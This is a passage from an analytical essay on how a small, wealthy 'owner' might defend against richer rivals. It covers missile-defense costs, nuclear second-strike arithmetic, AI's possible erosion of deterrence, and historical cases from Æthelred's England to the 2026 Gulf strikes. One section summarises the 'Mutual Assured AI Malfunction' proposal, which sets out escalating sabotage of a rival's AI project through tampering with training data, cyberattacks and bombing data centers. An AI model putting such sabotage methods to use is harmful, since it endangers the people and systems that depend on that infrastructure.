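An adversary could also build missiles that burn faster. In the model in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), burn time is a key factor in how many satellites the defender needs. If the system takes 30 seconds to detect a launch and release an interceptor, the interceptor has 220 seconds to reach a missile that burns for 250 seconds, like Russia's SS-18, but only 70 seconds to reach one that burns for 100. The area an interceptor can cover grows roughly with the square of that time, so the defender would need about ten times as many satellites against the faster-burning missile. The physicist Richard Garwin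 argued in 1990 that the Soviet Union could build such missiles if it accepted a lighter payload.

The government's figure for Golden Dome is about $185 billion, though CBO thinks it covers a shorter period and may leave out some spending. WMUK's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, says outside groups get very large numbers by multiplying the cost of older systems. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that he has also said the interceptors in space will not go into production if they are unaffordable.

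Even CBO's more expensive system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. On these figures, the United States can buy protection against a state with a few long-range missiles but not against one with hundreds. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's doubt that missile defense can ever reach saturation.

### A small owner and a richer attacker

The rival in the running example starts with $100 million for attack, which buys about 2,900 drones at $35,000 each. The owner has $10 million for defense, or $3,500 per drone, and can stop them all only if each kill costs at most a tenth of a drone's price. After 25 years, the rival can buy about 31,000 drones, and the owner has $54 million, or about $1,750 per drone. The owner's budget has grown more than fivefold, but each kill now has to cost half as much.

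The same owner is much safer from a poor attacker. An attacker with $10 million who spends 1% of it can buy two drones. The owner could fire a $5 million Patriot at each one and stay within the first year's budget, even at a cost-exchange ratio of 143.

The condition that deters profit-seekers does little to protect the owner here, because drones destroy property instead of capturing it. An attacker might use them for extortion, but a more likely user is a rival who wants to remove the owner and accepts the cost. The owner can lower its costs by keeping everything on one site and defending it with short-range weapons, but this also lets the rival concentrate its drones on a single target.

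Having the money may not be enough to get interceptors. Switzerland, a rich country with a small share of the world economy, had ordered Patriots. When American stocks ran low, it learned that its order might arrive late and threatened to buy a different system, according to CSIS. During a shortage, the producer decides who gets the next missile, and the producer could be the owner's rival. An owner who depends on someone else's factory therefore has to stockpile interceptors before a shortage begins.

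## How a small arsenal can deter a much larger opponent

An owner who can't stop an attack may still be able to make the attacker regret it. Nuclear-armed states have relied on this since the Cold War, and it is the clearest case in which an absolute amount protects the poorer side. A weapon that can destroy a city does the same damage whether the target country is ten times or a thousand times richer than the country that built it.

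This protection requires a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and could still retaliate. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that each side must be able to destroy the other even after being struck first, because otherwise both have a reason to attack first.

The French strategist Pierre Marie Gallois developed a theory of deterrence of the strong by the weak (*dissuasion du faible au fort*). Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute writes that it gave intellectual legitimacy to a small, independent nuclear force. President Charles de Gaulle reportedly said that nobody lightly attacks people who can kill 80 million Russians, even if they could kill 800 million French people in return. France had far fewer than 800 million people, so beyond a certain point the stronger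 side's extra weapons gained it nothing. This resembles the threshold form of the contest success function, except that the threshold depends on how much the opponent can bear to lose.

North Korea is a more extreme case. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. In a contest of budgets where both sides spent the same fraction of their wealth, North Korea could hold out only if the cost ratio k exceeded 1,000. Kristensen and Korda (2021) estimated that it had enough material for 40 to 50 nuclear weapons, though it may not have assembled that many. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700.

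We can't credit all of North Korea's safety to its nuclear weapons. Nobody invaded it between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006, and during that time it already had China as an ally and artillery within range of Seoul.

The threat of retaliation protects only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to keep, such as its territory or the survival of its government. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a stronger state might exploit this by taking a little at a time, so that no single loss seems worth a war.

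### How many launchers survive

Suppose a state has n launchers and an attacker destroys each with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

q^n

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a condition for when a first strike pays. Let π be the chance that the strike leaves nothing to retaliate with, and D the damage from retaliation. Leaving out the cost of the strike itself, the attacker's prize must be worth more than

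(1 − π) · D / π

The table applies both formulas to 100 launchers. It assumes that retaliation does the same damage however many launchers survive.

| Chance of destroying each launcher (q) | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Prize needed, as a multiple of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | About 38,000 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 168 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 |

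Better tracking can quickly undermine an arsenal's ability to deter. When q rises from 95% to 99%, the chance that a strike succeeds completely rises about sixtyfold, and a reckless leader might gamble on a strike that would have been absurd before.

The defender can keep the chance of losing all its launchers at 1% by building more of them. It needs 90 when q is 95%, about 460 when q is 99% and about 4,600 when q is 99.9%. A wealthy opponent can buy sensors that raise q, which forces the defender to pay for more launchers, but its wealth doesn't reduce the harm a surviving weapon can do.

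Launchers may also share a weakness. An attacker who learns to intercept their radio signals, for example, might find nearly all of them at once. Suppose q is equally likely to be 99% or 91%, depending on whether some new method works. The average is still 95%, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to 18%.

Having different kinds of weapons reduces this danger. If a state with 100 launchers and a q of 99% adds four submarines, each with an even chance of escaping, the chance of losing everything falls from 37% to 2.3%. This works only if the submarines don't share the launchers' weakness. The United States spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

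### The case that AI makes arsenals easier to find

Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was already making nuclear forces harder to hide and protect. According to their summary in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

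If each warhead has a 9% chance of destroying a silo, an attacker needs 49 warheads to be 99% sure of destroying one. A field of 200 silos would require 9,800, far more than the United States has today. If each warhead has a 90% chance, the attacker needs only two per silo, or 400 in all. Even then, two silos would survive on average, and the attacker would have only a 13% chance of destroying all 200. The defender might also launch its missiles before the warheads arrived.

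Lieber and Press thought that mobile weapons were becoming easier to find too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States has since gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send what they detect to commanders much faster. AI could help by sorting through more images and signals than analysts can. Winter-Levy thinks AI might make the area an attacker has to search and bombard orders of magnitude smaller.

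The most worrying conclusion for a minority owner is that the gap between stronger and weaker nuclear states will widen. The strongest states can protect their own arsenals while threatening others, but states with small arsenals will struggle to keep theirs safe.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a lead in AI could eliminate a rival's nuclear deterrent by making military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and space-based interceptors to stop any surviving missiles. The lagging state could build more silos, but each might cost more than the weapons needed to defeat it.

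Cutting the price of interceptors enough looks harder than Pimpale suggests, judging by his own figures. In his example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI lowers the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. Just matching the missile's price would take a tenfold fall. In the accounts he cites from two rocket companies, research and administration make up between about half and two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by two thirds to four fifths. That is a lot to assume, though Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of it, since production includes a good deal of office work and many components are expensive mainly because of design and testing.

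### Submarines, decoys and doubt

Submarines are the strongest reason to doubt that AI will soon undo deterrence. In a published exchange, *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Snyder and Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press's 2017 article gave no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were vulnerable. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined several technologies that might expose submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites. Only AI that processes passive sonar (listening for a submarine's own noise) offered better detection, and the gains were gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

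This contradicts Pimpale, who expects radar satellites to detect the wakes of moving submarines and laser satellites to detect submarines up to 200 meters down in clear weather, but concedes that satellites would detect them only briefly and that underwater drones would have to keep track of them. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, gives reasons to doubt that anyone could track a whole fleet. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. Stefanick also expects new sensors to help defenders more than attackers, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean.

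A small state can't count on the same protection. According to Cote (2019), whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on who owns them, who is hunting them and where. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Russia and China still keep theirs close to home, where ships, aircraft and mines can guard them. Cote reports that America's new class of missile submarine is expected to cost about $128 billion. Smaller fleets cost less, but they still require a great deal of absolute wealth.

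Mobile launchers can hide more cheaply, under netting or among decoys. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 900 decoys that look identical. An attacker with 500 warheads can hit only half of these targets, so about 50 launchers survive. If AI could recognize 90% of the decoys, only 190 targets would remain, and the attacker could send two warheads to each. The state can then improve its decoys, and Winter-Levy points out that many such countermeasures don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

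The attacker also has to trust its estimate. Nobody can rehearse a strike on every submarine and launcher at once, or test a cyberattack on a rival's real command network without risking discovery. If there is a 10% chance that the whole tracking system is wrong, the chance of total success can't exceed 90%, however high q appears to be. Destroying the rival's leadership may not prevent a retaliatory strike either. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch missiles automatically.

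How certain an attacker must be of destroying an enemy's arsenal is partly a matter of judgment. Many academics think retaliation with even a tenth of the arsenal would be so devastating that it hardly matters whether a first strike destroys 90% or 99% of it. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage anyway, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by the Japanese defense institute NIDS, describes optimists who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and didn't use it to disarm the Soviet Union.

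The more plausible danger is temporary. A lagging state's arsenal may be exposed for months or years if AI improves faster than the state can adapt. The state might not notice, because a rival that only got better at analyzing old satellite data would build nothing visible.

States may also react dangerously to threats that never become real. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles, and warned that others might respond by building more weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that states afraid of losing their weapons may keep them ready to launch on ambiguous warnings. A small arsenal can therefore keep deterring deliberate attacks while the risk of accidental war rises.

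### Sabotaging a rival's AI before it is finished

A lagging state could instead try to stop its rival from gaining the AI lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Any state that tried would expect the others to sabotage its project. Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that something like MAIM may be the default.

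The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project and then secretly sabotage it, perhaps by tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that the builder can do little about this. They write that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one could take three to five times as long to build and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars.

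If they are right, this helps poorer states, because wrecking a project costs far less than building one. But the threat works only before the project succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* objects to comparing the AI race with a nuclear standoff because a state can launch a nuclear second strike after losing nearly everything, while a state that has lost the AI race may have no way left to retaliate. Pimpale likewise expects sabotage to fail once the leader has trained sufficiently capable systems.

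The same survival arithmetic makes sabotage harder, because the saboteur has to stop every project. If a rival runs ten separate projects and the saboteur has a 95% chance of stopping each, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect satellites to spot a large national project easily, which would leave few to stop. They acknowledge that AI development may eventually need less computing power or less concentrated sites, which would make the threat of sabotage much weaker.

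Bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country would also probably start a war, so its owner may doubt that anyone would do it. As Winter-Levy observes, leaders know what nuclear war looks like but are much less sure how bad losing the AI race would be.

Obedient AI further weakens the case for sabotage. Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that states have reason to sabotage a rival's AI projects because the rival might dominate them or lose control of its AI. If every system obeys its owner, only the fear of domination remains, and states must work out which data centers are part of a bid for dominance and which just serve customers. The proposal relies on inspections to tell the two apart, perhaps by AI systems that report whether a site follows the rules without revealing its secrets.

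Small owners are themselves easy targets for sabotage. A superpower that loses one data center has others, but an owner with a single site could lose the whole business.

### Owners without such weapons

A private owner can threaten to damage a rival's property in retaliation for an attack, but this works much less well than threatening a city. If a rival could seize the owner's whole $1 billion and the owner has an even chance of retaliating, the retaliation must cost the rival more than $2 billion to make the seizure unprofitable. Once the holding has grown to $5.4 billion, the retaliation must cost more than $10.8 billion, so the threatened damage has to grow with the owner's wealth.

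If the rival isn't seeking profit, its growth weakens the threat too. A loss of $2 billion is 20% of the rival's starting fortune but only 2% of its fortune after 25 years. Nuclear weapons avoid this problem because they threaten lives and cities that money can't replace. A private owner who threatened anything comparable would be committing a serious crime, and their government would probably stop them.

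An owner can more safely threaten to make the property useless to whoever takes it. For example, a data center could erase its models and encryption keys if anyone seized it. The owner in the running example already deters profit-seekers who could capture less than 15% of the holding, so if erasure cuts what a thief could capture from 50% to 10%, robbery stops being profitable, however rich the thief is. The erasure should be automatic, since an owner under threat might give up the keys. Erasure would not deter a rival who wants the data center destroyed.

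AI might eventually make weapons of mass destruction cheap enough for many minority owners to acquire. Hendrycks and his coauthors think deterrence can restrain the superpowers but not terrorists and other less predictable actors, so they want states to keep such capabilities away from those actors altogether. Powerful states would probably apply the same policy to private owners, and might attack one who was close to getting a weapon.

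Owners who succeeded would have small, fragile arsenals. If a first strike has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher (q), an owner with ten launchers has a 60% chance of losing them all, compared with 0.6% for an owner with 100. Owners with so few launchers would be under pressure to fire at the first sign of an attack. With many armed owners, it would also be harder to tell who had attacked, so retaliation might hit the wrong owner.

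Accidents would also become more likely. Suppose each armed owner has a 0.1% chance per year of using a weapon by mistake or losing one to someone who uses it. The chance of at least one such disaster in a year is then about 0.9% with nine independent owners and 63% with 1,000.

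## Rich but weakly armed states as targets

Nuclear weapons are recent and few states have them. For most of history, a rich state that couldn't defeat its neighbors had to protect its wealth some other way, much like a minority owner. People tend to remember the states that failed, so a fair test must select cases without regard to how they ended. A state qualifies if it was richer per head than some power within reach and that power could expect to win a straightforward fight.

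| State | Its forces | Possible attacker and motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 991–1016 | Local levies, slow to gather | Viking fleets, for silver and later the crown | Repeated payments, then conquest |
| Song China, 1005–1127 | A huge army with few horses | The Liao, then the Jurchen, for payments and land | Over a century of peace, then loss of the north |
| Dutch Republic, 1672 | Strong navy, neglected army | France, for power and revenge; England, for trade | Partial occupation, full recovery |
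| Venice, 1797 | Small fleet and garrison | France, for plunder and land to trade with Austria | End of the state |
| Luxembourg, 1914 and 1940 | A few hundred soldiers | Germany, for a route into France | Occupation and later restoration, twice |
| Switzerland, 1940 | 430,000 mobilized men | Germany, which drew up invasion plans | No invasion |
| Singapore, since 1965 | Conscripts with modern weapons | Larger neighbors, in principle | No attack |
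| Kuwait, 1990 | About 20,000 troops | Iraq, for oil and relief from debt | Annexation, then restoration after seven months |
| Gulf states, 2025–26 | Expensive weapons and American bases | Iran, mainly to hurt the United States | Bombardment, no loss of territory |

Switzerland and Singapore fit the rule less well than some of the others, because they armed heavily and were weak only beside much bigger neighbors. The cases are also well known rather than randomly sampled, so they can suggest what decided the outcome but not how often rich, weak states fall.

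### Paying the attacker to leave

England in 991 was unusually easy to rob because it had a good silver coinage and a land tax that reached the whole kingdom. The king's officials could collect silver for a Viking fleet, so the fleet didn't have to search for it village by village. After the English lost a battle at Maldon that year, King Æthelred's government began paying fleets to stop raiding. The sums in the table come from the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, and historians disagree about how exaggerated they are.

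| Year | Payment in pounds | Next major attack | Cost per year gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 991 | 10,000 | 993 | 5,000 |
| 994 | 16,000 | 997 | 5,300 |
| 1002 | 24,000 | 1003 | 24,000 |
| 1007 | 36,000 | 1009 | 18,000 |
| 1012 | 48,000 | 1013 | 48,000 |

The amount England paid for a year of peace rose almost tenfold. Svein of Denmark conquered England in 1013, and his son Cnut conquered it again in 1016 and then collected another £82,500 to pay off his army.

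Some recipients did keep their word. The Norwegian leader Olaf Tryggvason took his part of the money in 994, promised not to return as an enemy, and never did. But other leaders had promised nothing, and each payment showed them how much England could raise.

Song China got much better value for its payments. In January 1005 it agreed to give the Liao, an empire on its northern border, 100,000 ounces of silver and 200,000 bolts of silk a year. The chief minister Wang Dan later put this at less than 1% of the cost of war. He had supported the treaty, so he may have understated the figure, but even if it was really 5%, twenty years of payments cost no more than one year of fighting. The peace lasted until the 1120s, although in 1042 the Liao threatened war and got the payment raised to 200,000 ounces of silver and 300,000 bolts of silk.

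The timing of the payments probably explains part of the difference. A Viking fleet took a lump sum, so it had no future payments to lose by coming back, whereas the Liao would have lost all of theirs by attacking. At 5% interest, 300,000 units a year is worth the same as 6 million at once. The Song also dealt with a single government that controlled most of the dangerous border.

While paying the Liao for peace, the Song also maintained an army that grew to more than a million men by the 1040s and took most of the state's revenue. They eventually broke the peace themselves by joining the Jurchen, a people from the northeast, in a war to destroy the Liao. The Song fought badly, which showed the Jurchen how weak they were. In 1127 the Jurchen captured the Song capital and emperor, and the dynasty lost northern China.

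The earlier break-even condition also shows when tribute makes sense. With s again the fraction of wealth W spent on defense and g the fraction an attacker could capture, an attack would bring in g·W − k·s·W, so the owner has to offer at least that much. Defense and tribute together then cost

s·W + (g·W − k·s·W) = g·W − (k − 1)·s·W

If k is 15, another $1 million of defense cuts the necessary tribute by $15 million, so the owner should keep adding defense until the attacker would stay away without tribute. If k is 0.5, the same $1 million saves only $500,000, and paying tribute is cheaper. Tribute therefore suits owners for whom attack is cheaper than defense. England may have been one of them, because it had a long coast and an enemy that could land anywhere. But the formula assumes a single attacker who keeps the bargain, and England never faced one.

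### The Dutch, Venice and Kuwait

By the usual estimates, the Dutch Republic in 1672 was about twice as rich per head as France. It had spent its money on the navy and let the army decay. When Louis XIV invaded with over 100,000 men, supported by England and two German bishops, he took three of the seven provinces within weeks. The Dutch offered him territory and a large indemnity, but he held out for more.

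The Dutch then flooded a strip of land in front of Holland, the richest province. The water was too deep to march through and too shallow for boats, so the size of the French army stopped mattering. This situation is close to the threshold form of the contest success function. The water froze in December, however, and only a thaw turned back a French force crossing the ice. Behind the flood, the Dutch used their excellent credit to rebuild the army, while their fleet kept the English from landing. Spain, the Holy Roman Emperor and Brandenburg joined the war on the Dutch side, and the Dutch had recovered all their territory by 1678.

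Venice's lagoon had kept out attackers for centuries, and the city still had several thousand soldiers when Napoleon arrived in 1797. But Venice had stayed neutral while French and Austrian armies fought across its mainland territory, so it had no allies, and its leaders doubted that they could hold out. On May 12 the Great Council voted to dissolve the republic. The French looted the city, and in October Napoleon handed it to Austria as part of a peace settlement. He wanted Venice partly as something to trade, so its position between two larger powers mattered more than its defenses.

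Wealth alone does not easily explain why the Dutch and Venetian cases ended differently, since both states were rich and could use water as a defense. The Dutch had kept a large fleet, and their government could borrow in an emergency. They also held out long enough for other states to decide that a French victory would hurt them.

Kuwait had no barrier to an Iraqi invasion. Iraq owed it about $14 billion from the war with Iran, accused it of depressing the oil price, and wanted its oil and coastline. About 100,000 Iraqi troops crossed the border on August 2, 1990 and controlled the country within two days. Kuwait could not have afforded an army able to hold them off for long.

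Kuwait's wealth attracted Iraq's invasion but also helped to reverse it. The government in exile kept control of about $100 billion invested abroad, where Iraq couldn't reach it, and paid about $16 billion toward the American cost of the war that freed the country in February 1991. The coalition had its own reasons to fight, since with Kuwait, Iraq would have held about a fifth of the world's known oil and threatened Saudi Arabia. Retreating Iraqi forces set more than 600 oil wells on fire. A United Nations fund financed by Iraqi oil sales awarded $52 billion in compensation and made its last payment in 2022.

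An owner can partly copy Kuwait by holding assets in several places under different protectors. One attacker then can't seize them all, and those that remain can pay to recover the rest. But Kuwait's investments did not prevent the invasion, and they could pay for a rescue only because a power stronger than Iraq was willing to carry one out.

### States that nobody invaded

Luxembourg is one of the world's richest countries per head and has an army of about 1,000. Germany occupied it in 1914 and again in 1940, despite an 1867 treaty that made it neutral. No country has attacked it since it joined NATO in 1949. It has since become far richer and is still almost unarmed, so neither wealth nor weakness explains the change. Its neighbors stopped fighting one another, and it gained powerful allies.

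Switzerland is harder to interpret because either its defenses or its usefulness to Germany could explain why Germany never carried out its invasion plans. In 1940 Switzerland had mobilized about a tenth of its population, and it prepared to fight from the Alps and to blow up the rail tunnels that linked Germany with Italy. It also supplied Germany with goods, lent it money and bought gold from it. The mountains had not protected Switzerland in 1798, when France invaded and carried off the treasury of Bern.

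Singapore comes closest to having bought its own safety. Its population is about one forty-fifth of Indonesia's, but it spends around 3% of an economy of about $550 billion on defense, while Indonesia spends less than 1% of about $1.4 trillion. Even if Indonesia put its whole military budget into an attack, Singapore would meet the earlier condition for holding out with a k of only about 0.7. That safety comes more from relative wealth than from absolute wealth. Singapore's economy is larger than Malaysia's and more than a third the size of Indonesia's, so it is not a minority owner in its region. Singapore also hasn't fought a recent war, so it is unclear whether its forces are as good as they look.

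### The Gulf states under American protection

After 1991 the Gulf monarchies bought American weapons and hosted American bases. Judged by their budgets, they aren't weakly armed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Saudi Arabia alone spent about ten times as much on its military in 2024 as Iran did. But the smaller monarchies have small forces and depend on the United States for most of their protection.

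Hosting Al Udeid, the largest American base in the region, did not protect Qatar from attack in 2025. In June, Iran fired missiles at the base after American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, as myportal.gr's *Ιρανικοί πύραυλοι έπληξαν πρωτεύουσες του Κόλπου* recounts. On September 9, Israel, itself an American ally, bombed a building in Doha, the capital, in an attempt to kill Hamas leaders. President Trump responded with an order promising to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to American security.

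Five months after that order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck the Gulf. The figures for the first two days in Long War Journal's *Iran expands retaliation for US-Israel campaign across Arab states (February 28–March 2)* (2026) add up to 372 missiles and 845 drones against the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain. Iran aimed more than half of them at the Emirates. A researcher quoted in Breaking Defense's *Gulf Arab states vow responses, as Iran unloads drones and missiles* (2026) said no one had previously targeted all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council within a day.

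Iran launched 4,670 attack drones and over 1,400 ballistic missiles before a ceasefire on April 8, according to a count by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, cited in Báo Mới's *Vì sao các nước vùng Vịnh phải xem xét lại hệ thống*. Defenders stopped most of them, but damage to energy facilities may have reached $58 billion. At $35,000 a drone and an assumed $1 million a missile, the attacks cost about $1.6 billion, so each dollar Iran spent may have destroyed up to $37 of property. Iran captured none of that wealth, so the break-even condition for profit-seekers would not have predicted the attacks.

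Hostilities resumed on July 7. Ten days later, debris from an intercepted missile injured a child in Qatar, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Qatar Says Child Injured as Missile Attack Intercepted* (2026). The attacks continued into the autumn on a smaller scale. On November 18, Bahrain and Kuwait reported air attacks, a day after American aircraft hit a missile site on an Iranian island, according to Gulf News' *Iran attacks Bahrain, Kuwait drone threats keep Gulf on high alert* (2026).

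Iran attributes its strikes on the Gulf states to their ties to the United States. Its foreign ministry spokesman said they had opened their land, waters and airspace to Iran's attackers, as Proto Thema's *Κλιμακώνεται η ένταση στη Μέση Ανατολή με τρίτο αμερικανικό αεροπλανοφόρο* reports. The IISS also thinks the American bases there may have been one reason for the strikes. But the bases can't be the whole reason, because drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais in 2019, and Iranian weapons hit airports, ports and apartment towers in 2026. Mint's *Iran attacks Gulf countries following fresh US strikes* lists Oman among the July targets, although Oman had been promoting talks. The Gulf's wealth makes attacking it a useful way to apply pressure, because damage there raises energy prices for everyone, including the United States.

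The protection may still be worth having. In a hypothetical case, if it cuts an owner's yearly chance of losing everything from 2% to 0.2% but adds a 10% chance of losing a twentieth of the holding in somebody else's war, the owner saves 1.8% of its wealth a year on average and loses 0.5%. The real figures for the Gulf are unknown. No state has annexed a Gulf monarchy since 1990, but it isn't clear that any neighbor since Saddam Hussein's Iraq has wanted to.

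Gulf governments seem to want more protection and less of the risk that comes with it. US Senator Chris Murphy says their leaders want the damaged bases rebuilt, though he would move some out of Iran's range. Al Lawati and Anderson (2026), in *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears*, report that the leaders feared both a wider war and the loss of American protection. The war has also drained the Gulf's own interceptor stocks, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026).

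Some Gulf states are looking for additional protectors. Saudi Arabia signed a defense pact with Pakistan in September 2025 and a wider one with Pakistan and Türkiye in August 2026. The wider pact treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Freer's *In America First era, Persian Gulf States are beefing up security* (2026) calls this hedging, not a break with Washington. Chatham House's *A new security strategy for the Gulf Arab states* (2026) recommends joint Gulf defenses and a non-aggression pact with Iran, with the United States in a more advisory role. If Iran kept to it, a non-aggression pact would address the cause of the recent strikes more directly than additional weapons would.

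### Does wealth attract attack?

These cases support both sides of the paradox of civilization described earlier, in which wealth tempts attackers and also pays for defense. Larger samples can help separate the two effects, but rich states differ from poor ones in many other ways. *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2013) partly avoids this problem by looking at where a country's oil lies. Oil can pay for an army wherever it is, but an invader can seize it more easily near the border.

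The study covers 606 pairs of countries that share a border or lie within 400 miles of each other by sea, and records when either used force against the other after 1945. The table gives the yearly chance of such force for an otherwise average pair. The rows for 100 and 300 km are calculated from the study's formula.

| Where the oil is | Chance of armed conflict in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has oil | 3.1% |
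| One has oil, 300 km from the border | About 3% |
| One has oil, 100 km from the border | About 6% |
| One has oil, right at the border | 11.6% |
| Both have oil, at the same middling distance | 4.1% |
| Both have oil, one at the border and one far away | 8.6% |

Full-scale war is much rarer, at 0.4% a year for the average pair and 2.6% for a pair where only one country has oil and the oil is at the border. If those risks stayed constant and each year were independent, the chance of at least one war in 25 years would be about 10% for the first pair and 48% for the second.

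Caselli and his coauthors distinguish a greed effect, the temptation to seize oil, from a strength effect, the army that oil revenue can buy. Once they controlled for income, military capability and location, a country's total amount of oil made little difference. The side with oil was also less likely to be the attacker. For a minority owner, this suggests that how easily others can reach an asset matters more than the owner's total wealth.

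The result rests mostly on comparing a country's relations with different neighbors. When the researchers looked only at changes over time within each pair of countries, most of the effects lost statistical significance, because too few pairs discovered oil or changed their border. Some neighbors may therefore have quarreled for reasons unrelated to oil. The journal version, *The geography of interstate resource wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2015), keeps the same main predictions.

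*Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) seems to contradict this. It found that states since 1945 have often seized, and even fought over, very small areas, and that the material value of the land largely fails to explain which disputes escalated. Altman and Lee suspect that officers often seize land to advance their careers. Both findings could be true, because Caselli and his coauthors counted every use of force, including clashes in which nobody took land. But if Altman and Lee are right, having little worth taking doesn't reliably protect an owner from attack.

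Wealth attracts profit-seeking attackers only if they can use it after taking it. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman asked whether conquerors can still do this in industrial economies, which depend on skilled people and complicated organizations. He studied five cases, including the German occupations of western Europe and the Japanese and Soviet empires, and concluded that a ruthless occupier can often profit, because it can take over the tax offices, railways and factories from the top, and most people cooperate when resistance is dangerous. By common estimates, Nazi Germany took about a third of French national income in a typical year of the occupation. With g at one third and k at 15, an owner would have to spend more than 2.2% of the holding on defense to make an attack unprofitable.

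The occupiers Liberman studied still needed people to work for them. An AI system that obeys whoever controls it would remove that need, so a captured data center could be even easier to exploit than a captured factory, unless the owner had set it up to erase its models and keys.

### How much the rule against conquest explains

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) examines why some states disappeared and others survived after 1816. Of the 207 states that existed at some point between then and 2000, 66 died, 50 of them by force. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially vulnerable. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Venice and pre-1945 Luxembourg fit this pattern. A state's own power was a surprisingly poor predictor of its survival. An owner whose data center could tip the balance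 between two much richer rivals may therefore be in more danger than one whose assets neither rival needs.

Fazal also found that violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Before then, a state vanished by force about once every three years, but there have been only a handful of cases since. In *State Death*, Fazal attributes the change largely to a norm against conquest, backed by the United States. Her essay *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) points out that even when the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, it left their borders alone. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the last attempt to absorb an entire recognized state was Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

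Dan Altman, another political scientist, disputes how much the norm against changing borders by force achieved. His *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) shows that attempts to take part of a state, which the norm should also have discouraged, remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. His later book covers 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

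Most of the small seizures are what Altman calls faits accomplis. Slides from the research company NSI (2018) define the term as taking a limited gain and hoping the victim will give way instead of escalating. They class Crimea in 2014 as a fait accompli and Kuwait in 1990 as brute force. The National Interest's *Wanna conquer some territory* quotes Altman's count of 82 such land grabs since 1945, compared with two cases in which a state gained territory by threats. A minority owner may likewise be more likely to lose one site or account at a time than everything at once.

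At about the same time as the norm changed, nuclear weapons made war between the strongest states far more dangerous, and the United States promised to defend many weaker ones. We can't tell from a single break in 1945 which of these changes mattered most. If Liberman is right, states did not stop conquering simply because it had become unprofitable. The norm may also be older than the postwar order. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, looks for its origins among the imperial powers of the nineteenth century, while they were conquering much of the world. If he is right, a rule against conquest can restrain strong states from conquering each other while leaving weaker societies exposed.

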